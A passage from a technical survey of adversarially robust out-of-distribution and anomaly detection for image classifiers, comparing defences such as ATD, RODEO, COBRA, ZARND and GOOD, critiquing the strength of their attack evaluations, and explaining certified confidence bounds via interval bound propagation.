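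Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that attacking one group at a time is the more realistic test. In that test, ALOE with the MSP score did slightly better than guessing against altered outliers and clearly better than guessing against altered normal images.

A change of 8/255 also may not always preserve the content of such small images. On a CIFAR image, it can have an $L_2$ size of up to 1.74. When Augustin and colleagues attacked robust classifiers, recognizable features of the target class, such as pointed ears or wheels, began to appear at a size of 1. They question whether a classifier should have to resist larger $L_2$ changes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues show altered images that look the same as the originals, but a more robust model may force an attacker to make more meaningful changes.

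### OSAD and the wrong target

*Open-set Adversarial Defense* (OSAD, 2020) trains without any outliers. It combines adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of the network's features, a decoder that must reproduce a clean image, and a self-supervised task, which needs no labels. These tasks are meant to force the network to learn what an image shows. An extended version, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), filters by feature channel as well as by position in the image, and lets training on clean images and training on their attacked copies inform each other.

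The OSAD paper tested detection on images altered to fool the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10, it barely lowered the AUROC, but their own attack on the detection score lowered it almost to the level of random guessing. The classifier's accuracy was lower under the first attack (41.9%) than under the second (77.7%).

For example, suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat", and the detector uses confidence as its score. An attack on the classifier might produce 88% for "dog". The label is now wrong, but confidence has dropped by only two points, so the detector correctly accepts the image as normal, and OSAD looks robust. An attack on the detector might instead keep "cat" as the top class but lower its probability to 40%, spreading the rest over the other classes, so that the detector rejects the image.

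### Two different results for ATOM on CIFAR-100

The two re-evaluations disagree about ATOM. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 72.8% with CIFAR-100 as normal data when they attacked only the outliers, with a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues measured between 0.2% and 15.0% with a smaller radius of 0.01. A larger radius cannot raise the true worst-case AUROC, so if both groups tested the same model on the same outliers, the 72.8% would have to be far too high.

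The outliers were not the same, and the choice can matter a great deal. Meinke and colleagues tested their retrained CIFAR-10 models on many collections at a radius of 0.01. These are some of the AUROC figures under attack, in percent:

| Outliers | ATOM, retrained | ACET, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 98.8 | 92.1 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 98.4 | 91.3 |
| Textures | 74.7 | 41.6 |
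| SVHN | 24.1 | 4.6 |
| OpenImages (source of the training outliers) | 22.3 | 5.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 22.0 | 3.4 |
| LSUN, cropped | 12.1 | 2.5 |

The same ATOM model looks almost perfectly robust on shrunken LSUN images but does very badly on cropped ones. It averages 55% over the six collections from the ATOM paper, but only 22% over CIFAR-100, SVHN and LSUN classrooms, the three sets of photographs in Meinke and colleagues' main test. Both retrained models also separated clean iSUN and shrunken LSUN images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 100.0%, so these images probably share some easy cue that small changes don't remove. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both groups, ALOE also did better on LSUN and iSUN, with an AUROC just over 50%, compared with between 19% and 23% on the other six collections.

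Easy outliers probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report only an average for ATOM, 72.8% over eight collections. A detector that failed completely on two of them would need to average about 97% on the other six to reach that figure. At the smaller radius, the published CIFAR-100 model failed on all four kinds of outlier that Meinke and colleagues tried.

The main cause is more likely attack strength. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATOM using 100 steps of PGD from one random starting point, with no query attack and no transferred images. They checked that more steps made no difference for HAT, OSAD and ATD, but they did not run this check on ATOM, a flat model of the kind where PGD tends to get stuck. Chen and colleagues had used a similar attack, with 100 steps and five restarts, and measured an AUROC of 82.3% for ATOM on their six collections.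 Both of these ordinary PGD attacks left ATOM with a fairly high AUROC, but the one study that added other starting points and a random search reduced it to close to zero.

A difference between models could also contribute. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not state whether they used the published ATOM weights or trained their own model, and a new training run can produce a much more robust one. The ATOM model that Meinke and colleagues retrained for CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 62.1% to 73.7% at 0.01 on the six collections from the ATOM paper. That is close to 72.8%, but the same model fell to between 10.4% and 23.5% at 8/255 on the four main test sets. Running the full set of attacks on the published weights, with all eight collections of outliers, would separate these explanations. Until someone does, 72.8% is best read as an upper limit that a stronger attack would probably lower. The failures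 that Meinke and colleagues found don't depend on such a test, because they measured them by running the detector on altered images. They cite these failures to argue for detectors with proven bounds, such as their ProoD.

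## Defences trained against attacks on both normal and outlier inputs

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both normal images and outliers at 8/255, the best earlier defence for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 41.5%. They attributed this to how the defences were trained. Adversarial training on normal images alone does not expose a network to outliers, and a fixed set of training outliers covers only a few of the kinds it may encounter. Some newer defences therefore generate outliers during training, while others rely on robust features from a network trained for another task. The designers of these defences ran most of the tests themselves, so the strength of each attack matters a great deal when judging the results.

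### ATD: robust features and a generator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence is the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). Its feature extractor $h$ is a classifier trained with HAT, with the last layer removed. A discriminator $D$ maps the features to a detection score between 0 and 1. During training, a generator $G$ turns random noise $u$ into artificial features and is trained to produce ones that the discriminator accepts. Features are easier to generate than images because they have far fewer dimensions.

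With normal images $x$ and real outliers $z$, the training objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x\log\min_{x'}D(h(x'))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\Big(1-\max_{z'}D(h(z'))\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_u\log\big(1-D(G(u))\big),$$

where $x'$ and $z'$ range over the perturbation balls around $x$ and $z$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the real outliers were photographs of food.

PGD alters the normal images and the real outliers but not the generated features. The generator is already trained to produce features that fool the discriminator, so its output acts as an attack. That output also keeps changing during training, and attacking it would make the unstable training worse. The measured benefit of not attacking generated outliers is small. In a version of ATD that generated whole images, attacking them lowered AUROC from 56.0% to 54.6%.

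These are ATD's AUROC figures in percent at 8/255, averaged over eight collections of outliers:

| Normal data | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

The attack was adaptive, taking 100 PGD steps on the discriminator's output with gradients passing through the feature extractor. AutoAttack lowered the figures by less than one point. So ATD is clearly better than its predecessors, but on CIFAR-100 it is not far above chance when both normal and outlier inputs are attacked.

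Much of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. When both normal and outlier inputs were attacked, AUROC was 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier. With the HAT features, it was 51.1% even when the discriminator was trained without attacks, already above the best earlier defence.

A two-dimensional example in the same paper shows why it is difficult to protect both normal points and outliers. Training on attacked normal points pushed the decision boundary away from the normal data, while training on attacked outliers pulled it closer. Where the two groups lie near each other, widening the margin for one narrows it for the other.

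### RODEO: outliers made from normal images

ATD still needs real outliers, and its results depend on the choice of outliers. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) retrained ATD and ALOE using house numbers, handwritten digits or noise as outliers instead of varied photographs. Both became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

They explain this with a simple model. Normal data follows a Gaussian centred at 0 and test outliers follow one centred at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are also centred at 4, the best boundary is halfway, at 2. An attacker who can move any point by 0.5 can then get 6.7% of each group misclassified. If the training outliers are centred at 7, the boundary moves to 3.5, and the attacker can push half of the test outliers across it but almost no normal points. A related result shows that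 if the training outliers all lie in one direction, the detector can miss outliers in the opposite direction.

RODEO therefore makes varied outliers that resemble the normal data:

1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard any that are too close. Add phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a normal image, up to between 30% and 60% of the way through a diffusion model's noising process.
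3. Remove the noise again while a version of CLIP steers the image towards one of the new words or phrases.
4. Discard the result if CLIP still matches it too well with the original class name.

A classifier with an extra outlier class then trains on attacked copies of the normal and generated images. Its output for the extra class is the detector's score.

The researchers attacked that output directly with 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts, altering both normal and outlier inputs. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the tests.

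| Normal data | Outliers | Radius | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | other collections | 8/255 | 93.2 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | other collections | 8/255 | 88.1 | 64.7 |
| 60% of CIFAR-10 classes | remaining classes | 8/255 | 79.6 | 62.7 |
| 60% of CIFAR-100 classes | remaining classes | 8/255 | 64.1 | 35.3 |
| one MNIST digit | other digits | 8/255 | 99.4 | 94.6 |
| one SVHN digit | other digits | 8/255 | 78.6 | 33.8 |
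| normal head CT scans | abnormal scans | 2/255 | 87.3 | 68.6 |
| intact products (MVTec-AD) | defective products | 2/255 | 61.5 | 14.9 |

AutoAttack and an adaptive variant of it lowered these results by at most 2.4 points. The results are weak on SVHN, the split of CIFAR-100 and the defective products. RODEO did very well on MNIST, so the digits themselves can't be the problem on SVHN, but house numbers vary far more in colour, lettering and background.

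How much the generated outliers help depends on the normal data. When the researchers replaced them with ImageNet photographs, AUROC under attack fell only from 70.2% to 69.3% on single CIFAR-10 classes, but it fell from 68.6% to 1.3% on head scans and from 94.6% to 42.8% on MNIST. Generating outliers seems worthwhile mainly when no existing dataset resembles the normal data.

Mirzaei and colleagues also attacked ATD with the same 1,000 steps. Its AUROC with both groups under attack was 69.1% for CIFAR-10 and 54.8% for CIFAR-100, within half a point of the original figures. ATD's designers had therefore probably used enough steps in their own attacks. The test was not independent, however, because three of them also worked on RODEO. RODEO scored about the same as ATD on CIFAR-10 (69.5%) and ten points higher on CIFAR-100. ATD did much worse when both groups came from one dataset. On the split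 of CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 49.0% even without an attack.

### COBRA and industrial inspection

A factory usually has many pictures of intact products, few of defective ones, and no class labels. COBRA, by an overlapping group, makes its training outliers by applying at least two random distortions to normal images, such as shuffling tiles, erasing a region or pasting part of the image elsewhere. It keeps a distorted image only if it is less likely than 95% of the normal images under a density model fitted to their features, and otherwise tries again.

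COBRA uses contrastive learning, which pulls two lightly altered copies of an image together in feature space and pushes all other images away. Pushing normal images away from one another does not separate them from outliers, so COBRA adds a term that pushes each image away from its own distorted copy. It trains on attacked versions of both the images and their distorted copies. COBRA scores a test image by its similarity to the closest normal training image.

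On MVTec-AD, Mirzaei and colleagues measured an AUROC for COBRA of 89.1% without an attack and 75.1% under 1,000-step PGD on the detection score, at a radius of 2/255. RODEO had 14.9% under the same kind of attack. Simple distortions probably resemble scratches and missing parts better than a diffusion model's images do. COBRA still reached 70.8% with cutting and pasting as its only distortion, but no more than 38.7% with outliers from any image generator they tried. Some products remained difficult, such as screws, for which AUROC fell from 74.2% to 36.4% under attack.

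The carpet result casts doubt on the attack, because AUROC was higher on attacked images (84.9%) than on clean ones (60.7%). An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so the worst-case AUROC can't be above 60.7%. Either the clean figure is wrong or PGD moved the scores in the wrong direction. Correcting this entry would lower the average only to 73.5%, but the same fault could have weakened the attack on other products. COBRA's results on MNIST have the same problem, with 92.8% before the attack and 96.4% after it.

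### Nearest neighbours on robust features

ATD's ablation suggests that robust features contribute a lot to its defence, and one method relies on them alone. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, took a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on ImageNet and removed its last layer. Their method, ZARND, stores the features of the normal images, sums a test image's distances to its $k$ nearest stored neighbours, and rejects the image if the sum is large. It trains no detector and needs no outliers.

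Small changes in the features cause only small changes in the score. If an attack can move a feature vector by at most $\rho$, its distance to any stored vector can change by at most $\rho$, by the triangle inequality. Suppose a normal image is 3 units from its nearest neighbour and an outlier is 8 units from its own. With $\rho=2$, an attack on both can change these distances to 5 and 6 at worst, so the outlier is still farther away. With $\rho=3$, they can become 6 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Robust training tends to make $\rho$ small, but running the detector doesn't require knowing its value, and ZARND has no proven limit on it.

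The designers attacked the distance score directly, with 100 PGD steps from one random start. In the COBRA paper, the group repeated the test with 1,000 steps and ten starts. Both attacks altered normal images and outliers. These are AUROC figures in percent, with one class at a time as normal data where a dataset has several:

| Normal data | Radius | Ordinary features, attacked | Robust features, no attack | Robust features, 100 steps | Robust features, 1,000 steps |
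|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 47.6 |
| MNIST | 4/255 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The same score failed completely with ordinary ImageNet features. Robust features helped a lot, but tests with the original attack overstated the improvement, by 15 points on CIFAR-100. The overstatement was larger with all of CIFAR-100 as normal data and MNIST digits as outliers, where the stronger attack lowered AUROC from 61.7% to 30.4%.

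The repeated test also allows a fair comparison with COBRA. On single CIFAR-10 classes, COBRA scored 62.3% under the stronger attack, only six points more than a method with no training of its own. On MVTec-AD, its lead was 45 points, perhaps because features learned from everyday photographs contain too little information about fine surface damage.

### A few reference images and a frozen foundation model

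Many foundation models have had no robust training, and retraining them is expensive. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) tries to protect a detector built on DINOv2 without changing the model. The detector needs only one to eight pictures of intact products. It divides a test image into 1,024 patches, measures how far each patch's features are from the closest reference patch, and averages the largest 1% of these distances.

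The closest reference patch can change at every attack step, which makes the gradient erratic. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network, DistanceProbe, to predict the distances, and attacked through it using 20 PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On three collections of product photographs, the attack cut AUROC from 75–98% to 21–34%.

The defence has two parts. PatchShift scores eight copies of the image, most of them shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median distance at each position. The shifts misalign the perturbation with DINOv2's patches. FeaturePurifier is a small network, trained on noisy and attacked copies of the reference images, that maps perturbed features back towards clean ones.

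They also tried an adaptive attack, which passes gradients through FeaturePurifier and averages them over ten random shifts. With four reference images, AUROC in percent was as follows:

| Data | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | Defended, first attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

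The range of 59% to 76% under the first attack is therefore too optimistic. It falls to 55% to 67% when the more damaging attack is used for each collection. FeaturePurifier contributed most to detection. On MVTec-AD under the first attack, it reached 78.4% alone, compared with 53.7% for PatchShift alone. Adding PatchShift to FeaturePurifier slightly lowered detection but helped to locate the defects.

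Even these lower figures may be too high, because attacks through DistanceProbe may be weaker than attacks through the true distances. The attack on ZARND used the nearest-neighbour distance directly and reduced the score with ordinary features to 0.0% on MVTec-AD at a quarter of the radius, while the attack through DistanceProbe left the undefended detector at 25.8%. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Attacking the defended detector through the true distances would help check this.

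Khan and Krawczyk write that they re-ran COBRA with a 20-step attack for comparison. Their figures for MVTec-AD and VisA match, to the first decimal, those COBRA's designers had published for 1,000 steps, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

### Stable embeddings and flatter training

Mirzaei and Mathis proposed AROS in 2024 to make perturbations die out inside the network. Khan and Krawczyk describe it as combining adversarial training on extra outliers with a neural ordinary differential equation, which treats an image's features as the starting point of a path. Training makes certain end points Lyapunov-stable, so that nearby paths stay close to them.

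In the simplest case, features $v$ follow $dv/dt=-(v-c)$ towards a stable point $c$, so a displacement of 1 shrinks to 0.05 by time 3. This helps only if the attack leaves the features in the region that leads to the right point, because features pushed out of that region contract towards a wrong point in the same way. The contraction also shrinks the attacker's gradient, so a convincing test has to rule out attacks failing because of zero gradients, which is what made ATOM look robust.

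Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used no training outliers at all. Their defence, SaGD, trains on attacked normal images and arranges the features on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space, which suits data with a hierarchy. Adversarial training tends to produce a jagged loss surface, so they look for flat regions of it by minimizing

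$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ are the network's weights and $\delta$ is a small change to them. The detection score depends on the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image.

SaGD's reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.8% without an attack and 94.7% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. That would put it 25 points above ATD's own result with both normal and outlier inputs under attack, but the attack on SaGD was almost certainly too weak. On CIFAR-100, PGD raised SaGD's AUROC from 87.3% to 88.1%, and raised that of a variant trained on PGD images from 60.3% to 75.4%. ATOM kept 72.6% on CIFAR-10, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reduced it to 6.7% by attacking both groups. An undefended Mahalanobis detector kept 73.6%. These results would be expected if the attacks, which came from a standard toolbox, targeted the class label instead of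 the detection score, the same flaw that made OSAD look robust.

Li and colleagues, an outside group, also tested ATD. Under PGD, they measured 79.6% for CIFAR-10 and 66.2% for CIFAR-100, both more than ten points above the figures from ATD's designers. AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, left ATD at 83.9% on CIFAR-10. A weaker attack can't confirm the original result, so the designers' lower figures remain the better estimate. The re-test also reported FPR at 95% TPR, which the original paper omitted. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, ATD accepted 27.5% of clean outliers and 57.0% of those attacked with PGD, and a stronger attack would probably get more through.

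## Certified low confidence around outliers by interval bounds

ATOM looked robust until stronger attacks broke it, and the same could happen to any defence without certificates. The Gaussian-mixture guarantee provided useful certificates only for noise far from the normal data. Bitterwolf and colleagues extended them to photographs with a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). Like outlier exposure, GOOD trains a classifier on a large set of outliers. Outlier exposure lowers the classifier's confidence at each outlier. GOOD instead uses interval bound propagation to compute a proven upper limit on the confidence in the whole ball around each outlier, and trains the classifier to lower that limit.

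### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. At the input, each pixel value lies within $\epsilon$ of its original value. IBP then computes the intervals for each layer from those of the layer before. Together, the intervals of one layer form a box with a centre $\mu$ and a vector of radii $r$. A linear or convolutional layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns this box into a new one:

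$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A positive weight gives its largest output at the upper end of the input interval and a negative weight at the lower end, so both widen the result. The ReLU function never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used IBP to train classifiers with certified labels and reported that the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

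Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5),\qquad f_1-f_2=2h_1-h_2.$$

With two classes, the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference between the logits. For the input $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and a radius of 0.1, IBP gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Value at the centre | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
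| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| $f_1-f_2$ | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| Probability of class 1 | 59.9% | 45.0% to 73.1% |

The certificate therefore guarantees a confidence of at most 73.1%. The true maximum is 69.0%, at the corner $(0.6,\,0.1)$, where $h_1=0.5$, $h_2=0.2$ and the logit difference is 0.8. A logit difference of 1.0, which gives the certified 73.1%, would require both $h_1=0.5$ and $h_2=0$, but the first occurs only when $x_1=0.6$ and the second only when $x_1=0.4$. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic computes each hidden unit's range separately, ignoring that both units depend on $x_1$.

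The extra 0.2 comes from $x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 2 to the logit difference through $h_1$ and subtracts 1 through $h_2$, so the net effect is 1. IBP adds the absolute values and gets 3. Multiplying the excess of 2 by the radius of 0.1 gives 0.2. The other input, $x_2$, lowers the difference through both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so nothing cancels and IBP is exact for it.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the tightness of a bound as the ratio of the true width to the computed width. In this example, the tightness is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. In a network with random weights, many positive and negative contributions cancel, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer. For two random linear layers with 500 units between them, the tightness is about 0.056. For four such layers it is at most about 0.003, so the computed box is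 more than 300 times too wide.

The network therefore has to be trained to have useful bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on IBP bounds adapts until the bounds are nearly exact. For MNIST digits and a radius of 0.3, IBP could not rule out a wrong label for 8.21% of test images, and a far slower solver reduced this only to 8.05%. In Mao and colleagues' tests on a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, replacing adversarial training with IBP training raised tightness from 0.001 to 0.803 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.2% to 63.0%. Tight intervals require weights that avoid cancellation, which rules out many functions that the network could otherwise learn.

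### From logit differences to a limit on confidence

With $K$ classes, GOOD needs an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on every difference $f_k-f_l$ in the ball. It subtracts the two rows of last-layer weights before computing the bound, which gives a tighter result than bounding each logit separately and then subtracting. Gowal and colleagues had introduced this improvement. Suppose the logits in the example are $f_1=3h_1$ and $f_2=h_1+h_2$. Separate bounds allow $f_1$ to reach 1.5 while $f_2$ is 0.1, a difference of 1.4 and a confidence of 80.2%. Subtracting first gives $2h_1-h_2$ again, which lowers the bound on confidence to 73.1%.

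The limit on the confidence then follows from the softmax formula:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\,p_k(x')\ \le\ \max_k\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

In a ten-class problem, if the upper bounds on the logit differences between classes are all 0.5, the confidence can't exceed 15.5%. If they are all 3, the limit is 69.1%, and if they are all 10, it is 99.96%. A certificate is therefore useful only if the logits stay close together throughout the ball.

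Bitterwolf and colleagues use this formula for evaluation but found it numerically unworkable as a training loss, because the bounds are enormous at first. They train on the largest of them instead. Let $U_\epsilon(z)$ be the largest $u_{kl}$ for an outlier $z$, counting the difference between a class and itself as zero. With normal images $(x_i,y_i)$ and outliers $z_j$, GOOD minimizes

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M L_\epsilon(z_j),\qquad L_\epsilon(z)=\log\!\Big(\frac{U_\epsilon(z)^2}{2}+1\Big).$$

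The logarithm keeps huge bounds from dominating the classification loss. A bound of 1,000 contributes 13.1 to the loss instead of 500,000. Near zero, the loss behaves like $U_\epsilon^2/2$, so training continues to reduce small bounds. If $U_\epsilon$ reaches zero, every class has a probability of exactly $1/K$ throughout the ball.

Adding the outlier loss at full strength from the start makes the network give uniform predictions for every input, and the network doesn't recover. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues started from a network already trained with a close variant of outlier exposure. They raised the radius to its final value over about 200 passes through the data and the weight $\kappa$ over about 300, out of 900 in total.

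### Sparing outliers that look normal

GOOD's training outliers, like ATOM's, came from 80 Million Tiny Images and still included some pictures of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 classes. A network can't have high confidence on a cat in the normal data and provably low confidence on every input near a similar cat among the outliers. When the loss requires both, the network becomes less confident on normal images.

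The quantile version of GOOD does not train for certificates on the hardest outliers. It sorts each batch of 128 outliers by $L_\epsilon$. For the fraction $q$ with the lowest loss, it trains on the bound for the whole ball. For the rest it uses $L_0$, which depends only on the outlier itself. GOOD80 has $q=0.8$, so it trains for certified low confidence on 102 outliers in each batch and ordinary low confidence on the other 26. GOOD100 trains for certified low confidence on all of them.

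The choice of $q$ makes a large difference when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and CIFAR-100 provides the outliers. The radius is 0.01, and the last three columns give AUROC in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
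| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise. GOOD100 has the strongest guarantee but separates clean images less well than an ordinary classifier, which had an AUROC of 84.3%. The gap between the last two columns shrinks as $q$ grows. For GOOD100, the true worst case lies between 54.2% and 54.7%, so a better attack or proof could change either figure by at most 0.5 percentage points.

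### Guarantees from near perfect to almost none

Results on other data vary widely. The table compares the AUROC, in percent, of GOOD and outlier exposure on the same network. The GOOD figures are for GOOD100 on MNIST and SVHN and GOOD80 on CIFAR-10.

| Normal data, radius | Outliers | Outlier exposure, attacked | GOOD, no attack | GOOD, attacked | GOOD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
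| SVHN, 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | 77.3 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | smooth noise | 8.0 | 96.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 11.0 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | smooth noise | 11.3 | 95.1 | 74.1 | 59.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 in grey | 92.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | clothing | 76.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | handwritten letters | 50.9 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

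The method succeeds most clearly on house numbers. The guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on the four main test sets, which included CIFAR-100 and uniform noise. Accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of an ordinary network with the same design. The designers also tested smooth noise, which they suggest is harder because house numbers are smooth too.

The CIFAR-10 guarantees are much weaker. Besides the figures in the table, GOOD80 had a guaranteed AUROC of 38.0% against SVHN and 55.2% against LSUN classrooms, which is below or close to guessing. GOOD is still provably more robust than outlier exposure, because an attack reduced outlier exposure to 3.7% and 20.0% on the same outliers. The same reasoning holds for every row of the table except the letters.

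It doesn't extend to ACET, which kept 74.5% under attack on CIFAR-100 and appears more robust than GOOD80. But ACET has no certificates, so its true worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%.

Attack results can make this kind of network look more robust than it is. Meinke and colleagues later ran the attacks that had broken ATOM on the published GOOD80 model, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was still 63.9%. The original attack had already reduced it to 48.2%, about 16 points lower, probably because it also tried images that fooled other models. The guaranteed AUROC is about 42%. Meinke and colleagues explain that GOOD's score is hard to optimize because an attacker has to raise the confidence in an essentially random class.

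The guarantees weaken gradually beyond the training radius. For GOOD80 against CIFAR-100, tripling the radius to 0.03 lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 42.3% to 32.6%. For house numbers against CIFAR-100, doubling it to 0.06 lowered the figure from 97.3% to 80.6%.

### Why letters have low confidence but no guarantee

Although trained without letters, GOOD100 separated clean letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for outlier exposure, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, while outlier exposure averaged 87.9% on letters. The letters "i" and "l", which often look like a 1, got the highest confidence.

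Both figures can be right because the guaranteed AUROC uses the proven limit for the ball around each letter, and that limit averaged 99.2%. Very few digits have a confidence above such a limit, so very few pairs count as correctly ranked.

Raising the confidence from 27.1% to 99.2% requires only a small average contribution per pixel. If the other nine classes are equally likely, the top logit leads by 1.2 at 27.1% confidence and by 7.0 at 99.2%, so the intervals have to add 5.8 to the lead. With a radius of 0.3 and 784 pixels in a digit image, an average contribution of 0.025 per unit of pixel value is enough.

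Part of the drop is real. A change of 0.3 in every pixel can fade existing strokes and add faint new ones, and an attack reduced the AUROC to 53.8%. The measurements show only that the true worst-case AUROC is between 3.3% and 53.8%.

The bound is probably loose around letters because the only outliers GOOD trained on were photographs. A hidden unit that outputs zero for every input in the box has an interval of zero width and adds no slack. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that most MNIST outliers lie in regions where the network's predictions are completely flat, which fits the average bound of 11.0% for greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Letters share pen strokes with digits, so they are likely to activate many of the units that recognize digits, whose intervals are wide. Training on photographs lowered the network's confidence on individual letters without narrowing the intervals around them.

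### What the certificates cost

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that certifying low confidence on outliers reduces accuracy much less than certifying a classifier's labels. The classifiers that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP had 85.2% accuracy on SVHN at a radius of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. GOOD reached 96.3% on SVHN at three times the radius and 90.1% on CIFAR-10 at a slightly larger one. Certified classification has improved since then, but a gap remains. Mao and colleagues reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified the labels of 62.0% of the test images.

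The likely reason is that the two tasks constrain the network on different inputs. A classifier with certified labels must keep the same label when a picture of a cat changes slightly and still distinguish cats from dogs, so it must be both stable and discriminating around the same images. GOOD needs stability only around outliers, where the desired output is always the same and even a constant function would be enough. Around normal images, the network can be as sensitive as any other.

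However, accuracy measures only whether the correct class ranks first, so it can miss other drawbacks. GOOD80's average confidence on CIFAR-10 was 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network, and its clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 was seven points below that of outlier exposure. The average proven upper limit on its confidence for CIFAR-100 images was 64.4%, almost the same as its average confidence on CIFAR-10, so a guaranteed AUROC below 50% is unsurprising.

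Meinke and colleagues add that the accuracy comparison depends on the network. IBP bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD uses an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. That network reaches only 90.1% accuracy even with ordinary training, while the ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues used reaches 95.0%. GOOD's network also needs more memory than a ResNet-50, a much deeper model. Results from Mao and colleagues suggest that extra depth would not help. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, whereas making the layers wider kept improving it.

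Bitterwolf and colleagues warned that IBP bounds can also make training fail completely, and Meinke and colleagues confirm that this sometimes happens. When they applied GOOD to CIFAR-100, no model exceeded 25% accuracy, although an ordinary classifier reaches about 77%. They used the settings for CIFAR-10, so better tuning might help, but the task is also larger, with 9,900 logit differences to bound for a hundred classes, compared with 90 for ten. Their method, ProoD, avoids this by certifying a single output that separates normal inputs from outliers.

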